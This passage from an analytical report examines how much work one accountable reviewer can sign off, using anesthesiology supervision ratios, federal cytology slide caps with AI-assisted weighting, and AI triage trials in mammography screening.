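Patients whose anesthesiologist covered three to four operations had a risk of a bad outcome 0.69 percentage points higher than the reference group, a relative increase of about 14 percent. That is one more patient with a bad outcome for every 145 operations. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.15 (95 percent confidence interval 1.09 to 1.21). For two to three operations, the risk was only 0.19 points higher, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.01 to 1.08, nearly included no effect. Most of the bad outcomes were complications, and only 0.45 percent of all patients died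 within 30 days, so the result does not mean that deaths rose by 14 percent.

After adjustment, patients in the one-to-one group did worse than those whose anesthesiologist covered up to two operations. This is the opposite of what a simple effect of workload would produce, and it is a reason to treat the results with caution. The researchers suggest that hospitals may staff one to one both for high-risk patients and when business is slow. If the sickest patients got their own anesthesiologist for reasons the records don't show, the matching didn't account for something important about them, and it may have missed things in the other groups too.

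Such gaps could bias the main result in either direction. Burns and colleagues note that hospitals tended to give the highest ratios to healthier patients and lower-risk operations, so any remaining differences in patients or operations would make high ratios look safer than they are. But an anesthesiologist may also cover four rooms because the whole hospital is stretched, and the study could not measure whether surgeons and nurses were overloaded too. An observational study cannot separate these explanations. The increase at three to four operations is large enough to take seriously, but the increase at two to three is weak evidence of harm.

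The sample also left out heart surgery, liver transplants, births, most nights and weekends, and anesthesiologists who work alone. An operation with a modest average ratio can still begin at the same moment as two others, and the average hides this. Too few operations averaged more than four to study, so the results can't show whether Medicare set the right limit. They do suggest that the risk may already be rising below it. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, told the university that covering four rooms is possible but should be reserved for situations the anesthesiologist thinks safe. His own hospital system rarely does it.

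The median operation in the matched sample took 106 minutes. If every operation took that long and each anesthesiologist worked 96,000 minutes a year with no gaps between cases, a rough estimate is that 100,000 operations a year would require 55 anesthesiologists covering two rooms each, or 28 covering four. If higher ratios caused the entire difference in outcomes, the 27 or so positions saved would come with up to 690 more patients harmed each year, about 25 per position.

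Nurse anesthetists dispute the premise that outcomes depend on the anesthesiologist. Their national association, AANA, wrote to the federal health department citing research that found no difference in complications between ways of staffing anesthesia. It also cited a 2010 study that found outcomes no worse in states that had opted out of a separate Medicare rule requiring supervision of nurse anesthetists. AANA's members would gain independence if lawmakers accepted this argument, just as anesthesiologists would gain work from lower ratios. The opt-out study compared states with and without a supervision requirement, whereas every operation in the Burns study had a supervising anesthesiologist and only the number of rooms varied. Supervision could therefore add little on average while an overstretched supervisor still makes some operations riskier, for instance if the team waits for someone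 who cannot come.

### Work that can wait

Anesthesiologists can cover few rooms because some of their work cannot wait. In the three-room example, the anesthesiologist is needed for 30 percent of the day, and the hospital pays for the other 70 percent mostly to have someone available. If every request could wait an hour, overlapping requests would only form a queue, and total minutes of work would set the limit, as in the staffing formula. One anesthesiologist could then handle the work from eight such rooms at 80 percent of capacity.

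Much AI output, such as a drafted contract or tax return, can wait in a queue for a few hours before someone reviews it, so Medicare's limit of four concurrent cases is a poor guide to how many drafts one person can sign. The limit is a better guide to how many AI agents one person can supervise as they act, if an agent can reach a point where it needs approval within minutes and cannot safely stop to wait for it.

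Simultaneous starts are a problem even for work that can wait. If clients all want their returns approved on the last day before a deadline, the firm needs enough signers for that day, which is more than an annual average would suggest. A manager can stagger the starts of ten software agents more easily than a hospital can persuade surgeons to begin later, but staggering helps only with demands that someone can schedule. In the Philadelphia records, about 15 percent of the critical minutes came from emergencies, which no one could have scheduled.

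## Cytology: a federal limit on slides per day

In cytology, the examination of cells under a microscope, one person's output depends on how many slides they can examine carefully in a day, and US federal law caps the daily number. Slides can wait a day, so cytology does not have the anesthesiologist's problem of two patients needing the same person at once.

Most of the slides are Pap tests, which check cells from the cervix for cancer and for changes that can lead to it. A cytologist (also called a cytotechnologist), a trained specialist who is not a physician, examines each slide first. Under the federal rules, reproduced on eCFR, if the cytologist finds anything from reactive changes to cancer on a Pap slide, a "technical supervisor", normally a pathologist, must confirm the finding and sign the report. The technical supervisor must also review every slide of cells from other parts of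 the body. The laboratory can report a normal Pap slide based on the cytologist's reading alone.

A pathologist is therefore the accountable signer for abnormal results, and the cytologist is in effect the signer for most normal ones. Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* that 72.7 percent of 512,177 Pap cases at ProPath, a large laboratory in Dallas, had only one reviewer.

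The rules also require two checks on normal results. An experienced cytologist or a supervisor must re-examine at least 10 percent of the negative Pap cases, including some from patients at higher risk, before the laboratory reports them. If a patient turns out to have cancer or a serious precancerous change, the laboratory must re-examine any negative slides it has kept from her previous five years.

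### One hundred slides in no less than eight hours

A person may screen at most 100 slides in any 24 hours, counting every laboratory where they work, and must spend at least eight hours on those 100, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. The limit falls in proportion for shorter days, so someone who screens for four hours may examine 50. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, told Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, that a laboratory with a single slide a year could break the rule by screening it in four minutes. He also said that if a cytologist exceeds the limit, the laboratory must have all of that day's slides screened again.

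The regulation sets 100 slides per day as an absolute maximum and forbids laboratories to use it as a performance target. The technical supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener, based on how accurate their readings are when others check them, and reassess it every six months. Bredt estimated in 2010 that 95 to 99 percent of cytologists had a personal limit of 100, so the requirement for personal limits seems to have made little difference.

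The cap came from the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which followed newspaper reports about "Pap mills". Ann Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that some laboratories had paid cytologists by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. She credits the cap with part of the improvement in quality since then, but says nobody had scientific backing for the number. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation by a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official, attributes the number to expert consensus.

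The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later timed 102 cytologists. According to Gutierrez, the median time for a full manual review was close to the 4.8 minutes that the cap implies. At the 75th percentile, 100 slides would take more than eight hours, and the cap might have to change. The median makes the cap look slightly better than it should, because a day's work depends on the average time per slide, and a few difficult slides can pull the average well above the median.

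The sample may not be typical either. According to CDC's study plan, *Image-Assisted Cytology Workload Assessment and Measure*, the agency intended to approach all 1,245 American cytology laboratories, but participation was voluntary. The study's contractor was the services arm of the cytotechnologists' professional society, according to CDC's *Image-Assisted Cytology Workload Assessment Survey* (2014), and the society's members had an interest in the result.

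Some state limits are lower. California's was 80 slides a day in 2010, and Moriarty said that European laboratories often work under less pressure for volume. New York currently allows 100 slides a day, of which no more than 80 may be gynecologic. A laboratory director may approve up to 96 for an experienced and accurate screener who examines only gynecologic slides. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), which contains revisions proposed in August, would raise the limit to 100 for everyone and remove the procedure for exceptions.

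The New York proposal would cut the minimum number of screeners from ten to eight in a laboratory that screens 800 gynecologic slides a day by hand. The effect would be much smaller where directors have already approved 96 slides a day per screener. The cap may not limit output in many laboratories anyway. Moriarty doubted that most cytologists reach 100 slides a day, since they seldom screen for more than seven hours, which gives a prorated limit of 87.

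### Counting slides that a machine has examined first

Regulators set the cap on the assumption that a person would look over the whole slide. In 2003 the FDA approved Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans a slide and directs the cytologist to 22 microscope fields. The cytologist reports the slide as negative if those fields look normal, but must review the whole slide if anything looks abnormal. A competing system, BD's FocalPoint, followed in 2008 with ten fields per slide. The FDA set limits of 200 slides a day for ThinPrep and 170 for FocalPoint.

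*Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* (Faison, 2012), a presentation by an FDA scientist, explains where those limits came from. Each manufacturer ran a trial in four laboratories. Cytologists could look only at the fields the machine selected unless they saw something abnormal there, because looking at the rest of the slide would have made the machine seem more accurate than it was. The researchers recorded slides and hours for each day, then dropped days of under four hours and data from cytologists whose accuracy fell. They took the 85th to 90th percentile of the hourly rates and multiplied it by eight hours.

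No cytologist in the trials reached the resulting daily rates, according to Elsheikh (2012), a pathologist who presented a professional task force's conclusions to the government's laboratory advisory committee. The rates also did not account for breaks or fatigue, and the timing left out computer work such as checking the patient's history and entering results.

The limits were also hard to apply. The manufacturers' instructions let laboratories count every slide once, whether the cytologist had seen the whole slide or only the fields the machine selected. Faison gives the example of a cytologist who examines 200 slides and fully reviews 100 of them. Those 100 full reviews alone reach CLIA's daily limit, without counting the time spent on the machine-selected fields.

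Faison estimated the length of the quick look by assuming that a full review takes 4.8 minutes. In the trial of the 2003 system, cytologists fully reviewed 22 percent of slides. In a 480-minute day of 200 slides, that is 44 full reviews, which take about 211 minutes. The remaining 269 minutes cover the quick look at all 200 slides, or about 1.35 minutes each. The same calculation for the 2008 system's trial, with 170 slides and a full-review rate of 31 percent, also gives about 1.35 minutes, which Faison took as some support for the estimate. But the 4.8 minutes were derived from the legal cap, not measured, and the trials did not record the time spent on each slide.

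By this estimate a quick look costs 0.28 of a full review. The FDA chose 0.5 in 2010 as simpler and safer, and CAP Today's *FDA guidance* (2010) printed the resulting rule:

- a full manual review counts as 1 slide;
- a review of only the machine's fields counts as 0.5;
- a review of the fields followed by a full review counts as 1.5;
- the total may not exceed 100 in a day of at least eight hours.

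### How the exception rate changes the cap

The exception rate is the fraction of items that need a full human examination after the quick or machine-assisted one. Call it *r*, and suppose a cytologist puts *N* slides a day through the machine. All *N* get a quick look, at 0.5 each, and *r* × *N* of them also get a full review, at 1 each. The total, *N* × (0.5 + *r*), may not exceed 100, so the most slides the cytologist may examine is:

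daily cap = 100 ÷ (0.5 + *r*)

The table compares this cap with the one that Faison's estimate of 0.28 would give. The last column shows how many cytologists would be needed to screen a million slides a year, calculated with the FDA's formula, if each worked 200 full days at the cap.

| Exception rate | Daily cap, quick look counted as 0.5 | Daily cap, quick look counted as 0.28 | Cytologists per million slides, at 0.5 |
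|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 357 | 25 |
| 10% | 167 | 263 | 30 |
| 22% (trial of the 2003 system) | 139 | 200 | 36 |
| 25% | 133 | 189 | 38 |
| 31% (trial of the 2008 system) | 123 | 170 | 41 |
| 50% | 100 | 128 | 50 |
| 75% | 80 | 97 | 63 |

The machine's advantage disappears at an exception rate of 50 percent, because the cytologist then does, on average, half a slide's worth of quick looking and half a slide's worth of full review per slide, the same as examining every slide by hand. At higher rates the machine lowers the cap. The cautious weight of 0.5 removed much of the gain that the manufacturers had advertised. At the exception rates in their own trials, the new caps were 139 and 123 slides a day instead of 200 and 170.

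The workload allowed with the same device therefore varies between laboratories. A laboratory that mostly screens healthy women may have few exceptions, while one serving a clinic for women with earlier abnormal results will have many. The trial of the 2008 system deliberately included extra abnormal slides, which probably helps explain its higher rate.

The weights can apply to any two-stage review. If a quick look takes a fraction *q* of the time of a full review, and a fraction *r* of the items then need a full review, the signer's output is multiplied by 1 ÷ (*q* + *r*). The arrangement saves time only when *q* + *r* is less than 1. If a quarter of the items still need a full review, output can rise at most fourfold, even if the quick look takes no time.

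### What happens when cytologists speed up

The formula treats the exception rate as a property of the slides, but it also depends on the cytologist. Elsheikh describes two studies, one of them his own, of cytologists who used an imaging system while their daily workload rose. Above 100 slides a day, they spent less time on each field, sent fewer slides to full review, reported fewer abnormalities and missed a larger share of those present. In his own study, they also reported fewer borderline results, and a larger share of these came from patients who tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer. He concluded that the cytologists had started to ignore the less obvious abnormalities.

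Any cap that depends on exceptions has this weakness. A cytologist who skips a full review saves 4.8 minutes and lowers their counted workload by one slide, so the formula allows them to examine more slides. The 10 percent rescreen is meant to catch the resulting errors, but it covers only a sample.

In November 2011, a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended a maximum of 70 slides a day with these systems, but the federal cap is still 100. Gagnon (2012), in *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*, reports that four other professional organizations, including the cytotechnologists' society, endorsed the recommendation unanimously. The members of these organizations would gain work from a lower cap, but the studies Elsheikh describes support some reduction.

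In 2016, Gutierrez proposed instead that the imaging system give each cytologist their own weights. These would start from the CDC study's median times and change with that person's performance over, for example, the previous two to four weeks. They could stay within a range taken from the study. Such weights would be more accurate for a fast but careful reader, but they would also give a hurried reader a higher cap unless the calculation included missed abnormalities as well as minutes. The FDA's later decisions still use weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

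### An AI system that counts as half a slide

The newest system, Hologic's Genius Digital Diagnostics System, reached the American market in 2024 and replaces the microscope fields with pictures on a screen. It photographs the whole slide, and a neural network selects the cells that matter most for the diagnosis and arranges them in a gallery of five rows, with six main pictures in each and six more available. The cytologist must look at the entire gallery and can also move around the image of the whole slide. If the diagnosis is still uncertain, someone should examine the glass slide under a microscope.

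FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, the decision that authorized the device, counts a gallery review as 0.5 of a slide and a gallery review followed by a full review of the glass slide as 1.5. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), the instructions for use, gives the same weights and a limit of 200 cases a day if none needs a glass slide review. In the FDA's second worked example, 180 cases reviewed only in the gallery and six reviewed both ways count as 99 slides.

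The weights are the same as in 2010, but the rule for when a full review is required is less strict. With the older imager, any abnormality in the fields required one. With Genius, a cytologist who is sure that the cells in the gallery are abnormal can report them without going to the microscope, so the rate of full reviews can be much lower for the same patients. A person still looks at every case with Genius, whereas AI triage of mammograms can reduce the number of radiologists who read a scan.

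Hologic tested the system in four laboratories with 1,994 slides and 12 cytologists. The cytologists' median review times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per slide, and 11 of the 12 were below the 144 seconds that a limit of 200 slides a day allows. The FDA found almost no relation between a cytologist's speed and accuracy, but 12 people are too few to rule one out. The test also compared naturally fast readers with slow ones, whereas the studies Elsheikh described made the same person work faster.

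Reviewers using Genius detected 81.5 percent of the high-grade changes and cancers, compared with 74.0 percent for manual review. They also raised more false alarms, correctly classifying 94.8 percent of the less serious cases, compared with 97.2 percent for manual review. Among the cancer cases, four of 96 Genius reviews and one of 96 manual reviews were negative, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

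### Halved review time, a fifth fewer screeners

The Dallas laboratory measured the effect of Genius twice, first in a simulation. In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025) had two pairs of reviewers, each a cytologist and a pathologist, review 1,500 consecutive cases with both the older ThinPrep imager and Genius. Average time per case, including the pathologist's time where needed, fell from 138.0 seconds with the older imager to 70.1 seconds with Genius. Cytologists' time alone fell from 133.2 to 64.8 seconds.

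More cases also went to the pathologists with Genius than with the older imager, 247 compared with 153. Reviewers using Genius agreed with the original diagnosis on 92.0 percent of normal cases, compared with 96.1 percent for the older imager. Murphy and colleagues suggest that inexperience with the new system may explain part of the difference. Even with the extra cases, total review time fell from about 56 hours to 28.5. But the reviewers did not have the usual clinical information or record system, and the study left out quality control, so the times do not cover the whole job.

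In the second study, Weatherhead and colleagues used actual laboratory records to compare the 18 months to June 2024 with the eight months after the laboratory introduced Genius on August 1, 2024.

| Daily average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed by cytologists | 747.8 | 758.4 | +1% |
| Cytologists reviewing | 10.4 | 8.1 | −22% |
| Cases per cytologist | 74.5 | 94.7 | +27% |
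| Cases reviewed by pathologists | 106.0 | 145.3 | +37% |
| Pathologists reviewing | 4.4 | 3.4 | −23% |
| Cases per pathologist | 24.5 | 47.3 | +93% |

If cytologists did nothing but review cases on the system, halving the review time would have halved their number, to about five. One reason it did not is that the laboratory does its quality check manually, by fully rescreening the glass slides under a microscope, and Genius does not speed that up.

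The study counted 65,060 quality control cases, about 11 percent of all cytologists' reviews. If each takes 4.8 minutes and the other reviews take the times from the simulation, 100 reviews would have taken about 250 minutes before the change and 149 after it. That is a reduction of 40 percent, compared with 51 percent for the other reviews alone. Quality control would rise from about a fifth of the cytologists' review time to more than a third.

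Other duties account for much of the remaining gap. Eight cytologists worked steadily through both periods. Four were senior staff who did all the quality control as well as the five-year look-backs, slides from other parts of the body and other laboratory tasks. Their daily caseloads rose by only 5 to 17 percent. The other four, who were newer and screened only Pap tests, increased their caseloads by 79 to 110 percent, about what the timing study would predict. The paper emphasizes the average increase for the eight, 53.5 percent, but the increase for the whole laboratory was 27 percent.

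Some of the newer cytologists' gain may be ordinary learning. They had started screening in January 2024, and Weatherhead and colleagues acknowledge that these cytologists might have become faster with the old system too. The records do not show which cases the cytologists screened with Genius and which by hand, and changes in staff or season could have affected the averages. One of the study's five authors and two of the simulation's eight worked for Hologic, which sells the system. Independent laboratories should repeat the comparison before anyone uses its figures to plan staffing.

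The federal cap probably did not limit the laboratory's staffing after the change. If 11 percent of the 758 daily reviews were manual quality checks and a tenth of the rest needed both kinds of review, the day's work would count as about 490 slides. At the legal maximum of 12.5 slides an hour, that would take 39 hours, or less than five hours for each of the 8.1 cytologists. Individual cytologists may still have been close to their limits, especially those reading glass slides.

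It is also unclear whether the laboratory found more disease. The share of negative results fell from 93.8 to 91.8 percent, which the researchers interpreted as better detection, but they did not check the additional abnormal results against biopsies. Genius produced more false alarms than manual review in Hologic's trial, so some of the additional abnormal results could be from healthy women who now need follow-up.

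Each additional abnormal result also needs a pathologist's signature. In the simulation, pathologists took an average of 55.0 seconds per case with the old system and 35.8 with Genius. At those speeds, the real Pap caseloads would take all the pathologists together about 97 minutes a day to review before the change and 87 after it. The extra cases used up most of the time saved. Cases per pathologist nearly doubled, mainly because there were more cases and fewer pathologists. The federal cap would not have prevented this, because it does not count slides that a cytologist has already examined.

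## Radiologists: reading volumes without a legal cap

Radiologists are physicians who interpret X-rays and other scans. Their work resembles cytology, since they search images for signs of disease and sign a report on their findings. Federal rules limit how many slides one person can examine per day, but American law sets no such limit for scans, so the amount of work behind one radiologist's signature depends on practice.

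In breast screening, women without symptoms have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every two or three years, and nearly all the results are normal. In much of Europe two people read every mammogram, which is hard to sustain where radiologists are scarce. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) put the United Kingdom's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30 percent and cited a forecast that it would reach 40 percent by 2028.

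### Seconds per examination

Norway's screening database records how long each reading takes. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, analyzed 438,484 readings from 2024. After excluding the 0.6 percent of readings that lasted more than ten minutes, which they assumed had been interrupted, they found a median of 25 seconds and a mean of 41 seconds. An examination normally consists of four images, so the mean is about ten seconds per image.

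At 41 seconds each, a radiologist would read about 88 examinations an hour. An earlier edition of the European screening guidelines recommended 60, and the cytology cap allows 12.5 slides an hour. Reading slides is a different task, so the comparison is loose, but it shows how much faster a profession may work when the law sets no minimum time.

The study used only aggregated data, so it can't show whether the quickest readings missed more cancers. A 15-second reading may mean that the image was obviously normal or that the radiologist was tired. Hovda and colleagues warn that the recorded times omit some of the work around each reading, and they assumed a full minute per reading in their own estimates.

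Yearly volumes are modest by comparison. The 95 Norwegian radiologists who took part in screening made about 494,000 readings in 2024, or roughly 5,200 each. One center with two radiologist positions screened 15,935 women, and another with ten positions screened 20,598. With two readings per woman, that is about 15,900 readings per position at the first center and 4,100 at the second, although some of the positions may have been vacant. The difference is partly due to how much of their working time radiologists spent reading mammograms, which was 21 percent at the first center, 5 percent at the second and 9 percent nationally.

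### Two signers for each examination

In double reading, two people separately examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, though in some services the second reader can see the first one's decision. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes double reading as the usual arrangement outside the United States and single reading as normal within it.

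Two readers sometimes disagree, so programs need a way to settle the result. In Norway each radiologist scores each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either scores a breast 2 or higher, radiologists discuss the case at a consensus meeting, as they did for 7.2 percent of examinations in 2024. English services call this step arbitration. Some arbitrate only when the readers disagree, while others arbitrate every case that either reader wants to recall. Across the five British services that Kelly and colleagues studied, the arbitration rate ranged from 2.7 to 12.1 percent, largely because these local rules differ.

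Mammography screening has a stricter sign-off rule than any of the professions discussed so far, since every item needs two accountable signers. The English program requires two human readers. The German program requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In England, specially trained radiographers, who normally take the images, may also read them.

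### The MASAI trial: one reader or two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could select the examinations that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading.

Software called Transpara gave every examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. The Hospitalist lists 1 to 7 as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate and 10 as high. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

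In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group, or 1.16 and 2.08 per woman, a reduction of 44 percent. *First randomized trial finds AI-supported mammography screening is safe* (Medical Xpress, 2023) described this as almost halving the workload. For the full trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported 61,248 readings for 53,043 women with AI and 109,692 for 52,872 women without it, a reduction of 44.2 percent.

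The control group's total is about 3,900 more than two readings per woman, probably because it includes consensus meetings. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that radiologists held these meetings for 3.7 percent of the control group and 3.8 percent of the AI group. Counting each meeting as two readings gives almost exactly the excess. If the AI group's total also includes meetings counted this way, only about 8 percent of its examinations had two readers.

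Radiologists detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. They recalled slightly more women with AI, 1,110 compared with 1,027, but the difference could be due to chance, and the false-positive rate hardly changed. In the interim analysis, radiologists had also found more cancers with AI, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the difference was not quite statistically significant.

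A higher detection rate doesn't prove that one reader with AI misses less, because the extra cancers might be slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

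The trial doesn't establish the 12 percent reduction in interval cancers reported in news coverage, including AusDoc's headline. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit anything from a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. The trial's preset margin allowed an increase of up to 20 percent, and the upper end of the interval falls just inside it. The trial supports the conclusion that removing most second readings, while giving the remaining reader AI support, did not make screening much worse by this measure.

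Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. Most of this gain came from the 76 additional cancers that radiologists found at screening in the AI group, since the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). Some of the other additional cancers would presumably have appeared at the next screening or later, and some might never have caused symptoms. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the control group. But it also had 270 invasive cancers compared with 217, so harmless disease is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

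The trial removed most second readings from the AI group and also gave its radiologists the software's marks on the images, so the results can't show how well a lone radiologist would do without the marks.

### Denmark's program and the English evaluations

The Capital Region of Denmark introduced a similar system in routine screening on November 18, 2021. Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues (2024), in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, compared 60,751 women screened before that date with 58,246 screened afterwards. One of 19 senior breast radiologists read each examination that the software scored as likely normal, and two radiologists with AI support read each of the others.

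The region was more cautious than the Swedish researchers about what counted as likely normal. At first only examinations with scores up to 5 qualified for a single reading, and in May 2022 the limit rose to 7. Reading every examination in the second group twice would have taken 116,492 readings, of which the program saved 38,977, or 33.5 percent. This left an average of 1.33 readings per woman, which implies that 67 percent of the examinations had one reader. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* gives the share as about 70 percent.

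Recalls fell from 3.09 to 2.46 percent of women, and cancer detection rose from 0.70 to 0.82 percent. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would give, because other things changed between the two periods. The typical gap since a woman's previous screening grew from 845 to 993 days, which gave cancers five more months to become visible and could by itself have raised the detection rate. The study also guaranteed only 180 days of follow-up, too short to count the cancers that the single readers missed. In an editorial quoted by RSNA, Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald urged some skepticism because clinics had used an older generation of computer-aided detection for decades without improving accuracy.

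In England, Kelly and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, evaluated a different arrangement, in which AI replaces the second reader for every examination. They applied Google's system to old mammograms from 115,973 women and simulated the effect on staff. Human readings before arbitration fell by 46.4 percent, from 249,916 to 133,943. The reduction was less than half because the software could not process about 7 percent of the examinations, which still needed two human readers.

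Arbitration readings rose by 60.3 percent, from 7,740 to 12,408, since the software often wanted to recall women whom the human reader had cleared. Arbitration takes longer than an ordinary reading. The totals that Kelly and colleagues give correspond to counting each arbitration reading as five ordinary ones:

- without AI, 249,916 + 5 × 7,740 = 288,616
- with AI, 133,943 + 5 × 12,408 = 195,983

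The saving in reading time is therefore 32.1 percent, about two-thirds of the saving in the number of readings. If arbitration took ten times as long as an ordinary reading, the saving would fall to 21 percent, and if it took about 25 times as long, there would be no saving. The cytology rule is similar in that a full review counts as more work than a quick look, and the exception rate limits the gain.

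The extra arbitration may also fall on scarcer staff. Kelly and colleagues note that some services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitration. In those services, AI would save radiographers' time but add to radiologists' work, much as the AI system at the Dallas cytology laboratory sent more cases to pathologists.

Warren and colleagues tested the arbitration step with 22 human readers, who worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases drawn from 50,000 women at two London centers. The number of arbitrations rose by 142 percent at the center that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22 percent at the center that already arbitrated every recall. They reported an overall saving in reading time of 40 percent, again counting an arbitration as five readings. With that weight, their published totals give a saving of about 34 percent, closer to Kelly and colleagues' figure.

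The human arbitrators also removed most of the improvement in detection. Before arbitration, one reader with AI flagged 32.4 percent of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, compared with 15.4 percent for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8.8 percent for the reader with AI and 5.9 percent for the two readers. The arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer or developed it before or at the next screening. They had some grounds for doing so, since the software had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women whose cancer location was on record. But in 24 of the 84, it had marked the cancer and nothing else.

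A signer who can overrule the software will therefore sometimes dismiss a correct warning. Warren and colleagues suggest that better explanations from the software might help. Hovda and colleagues mention the opposite risk, that radiologists who see the AI's score while they read will accept it too readily.

Other British evaluations found savings of similar size. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, a study of 306,839 past cases from three regions, estimated that using AI as the second reader would reduce workload by 38.3 to 43.7 percent. All of these figures come from applying software to mammograms that people had already read. Kelly and colleagues also ran their system at 12 London sites in 2023 without letting it affect patients, and the results showed that the savings are fragile. The software initially flagged 11.3 percent of women for recall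 at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 percent for the first human reader. The researchers had chosen its threshold using mammograms from 2016, and newer ones differed enough that the threshold no longer worked well.

After the threshold adjustment, the AI recall rates were 6.7 and 10 percent. Every recall the human reader disagrees with goes to arbitration. In the simulation, five more arbitration readings per 100 women would have cut the time saved from 32 to about 21 percent.

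### Why two-reader screening can at most halve its readings

As long as every examination must have one human reader, a program with double reading can save at most 50 percent of its readings, even with a perfect risk score. If a share *s* of examinations has one reader and the rest have two, the saving in readings is *s* ÷ 2. In Denmark, *s* was 67 percent, so the saving was 33.5 percent.

The same reasoning gives no saving for the United States, where one radiologist reads each screening mammogram. As long as that reader remains, software can reduce the work only by making each reading faster.

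Triage probably cuts reading time by less than it cuts the number of readings, even without arbitration. Hovda and colleagues point out that low-risk examinations may take less time to read than high-risk ones, and triage removes second readings from the low-risk group. Suppose a low-risk examination takes 30 seconds to read and a high-risk one 90, and that 8 percent are high-risk. Giving the low-risk examinations one reader instead of two would cut readings by 46 percent but reading time by only 40 percent.

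Reading is also less than half of the work that screening creates for radiologists. Hovda and colleagues estimated that Norway's radiologists spent 6.5 working years on screening readings in 2024, 2.9 on consensus and 6.2 on assessing recalled women. They assumed that each assessment takes a radiologist 60 minutes, the usual slot at Norwegian centers. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 3.3 working years, or 4.5 percent of all the work at the breast centers.

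One additional recall therefore takes as much time as 60 readings. If AI replaced every second reader but the recall rate rose from 3.2 to about 4.9 percent, the program would save no time. The following rough comparison, per 1,000 women screened, applies these Norwegian times to the Swedish and Danish results and to a Spanish trial, described below, in which AI cleared some examinations alone.

| Program | Fewer readings | Reading time saved | Change in recalls | Net radiologist time saved |
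|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | 44.2% | 920 minutes | 1.5 more | 830 minutes |
| Capital Region, Denmark | 33.5% | 670 minutes | 6.3 fewer | 1,050 minutes |
| AITIC, Spain | 63.6% | 1,270 minutes | 7 more | 850 minutes |

On these assumptions, Denmark saved the fewest readings and the most time. The Danish time saving assumes that AI caused the drop in recalls, which the before-and-after comparison can't establish. The Swedish increase in recalls may be chance. But a planner who counts only readings could rank the three arrangements in the wrong order.

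Under the staffing formula, if each reading takes one minute and a radiologist works 96,000 minutes a year, reading a million examinations twice requires about 21 radiologists, and reading them once requires about 10. Assessing the 32,000 women recalled at the Norwegian rate would require another 20 in either case.

Hospitals might not use the time AI saves to employ fewer radiologists. Andreas Lauritzen told RSNA that AI frees Danish radiologists for high-risk screenings and for diagnosing women after a recall. In the GEMINI study at a Scottish service, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read every mammogram as usual, and two or three senior readers looked again if the software disagreed with a decision not to recall. SelectScience's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*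 (2026) reports that detection rose by 10.4 percent. It also gives a potential workload reduction of more than 30 percent, but that would require a different arrangement, because the one used on patients could only add to the readers' work. The software's developer was part of the evaluation team.

### Examinations that no human reads

Saving more than 50 percent requires some examinations to have no human reader. If a share *z* of examinations has none, the saving becomes *s* ÷ 2 + *z*.

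A Spanish trial, AITIC, tested this on 31,301 women who had routine screening between 2022 and 2024. Institut national du cancer's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* reports that the paired trial compared a partly automated strategy with standard double reading on the same examinations. The partly automated strategy used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. Examinations that the software classified as low-risk counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read the others.

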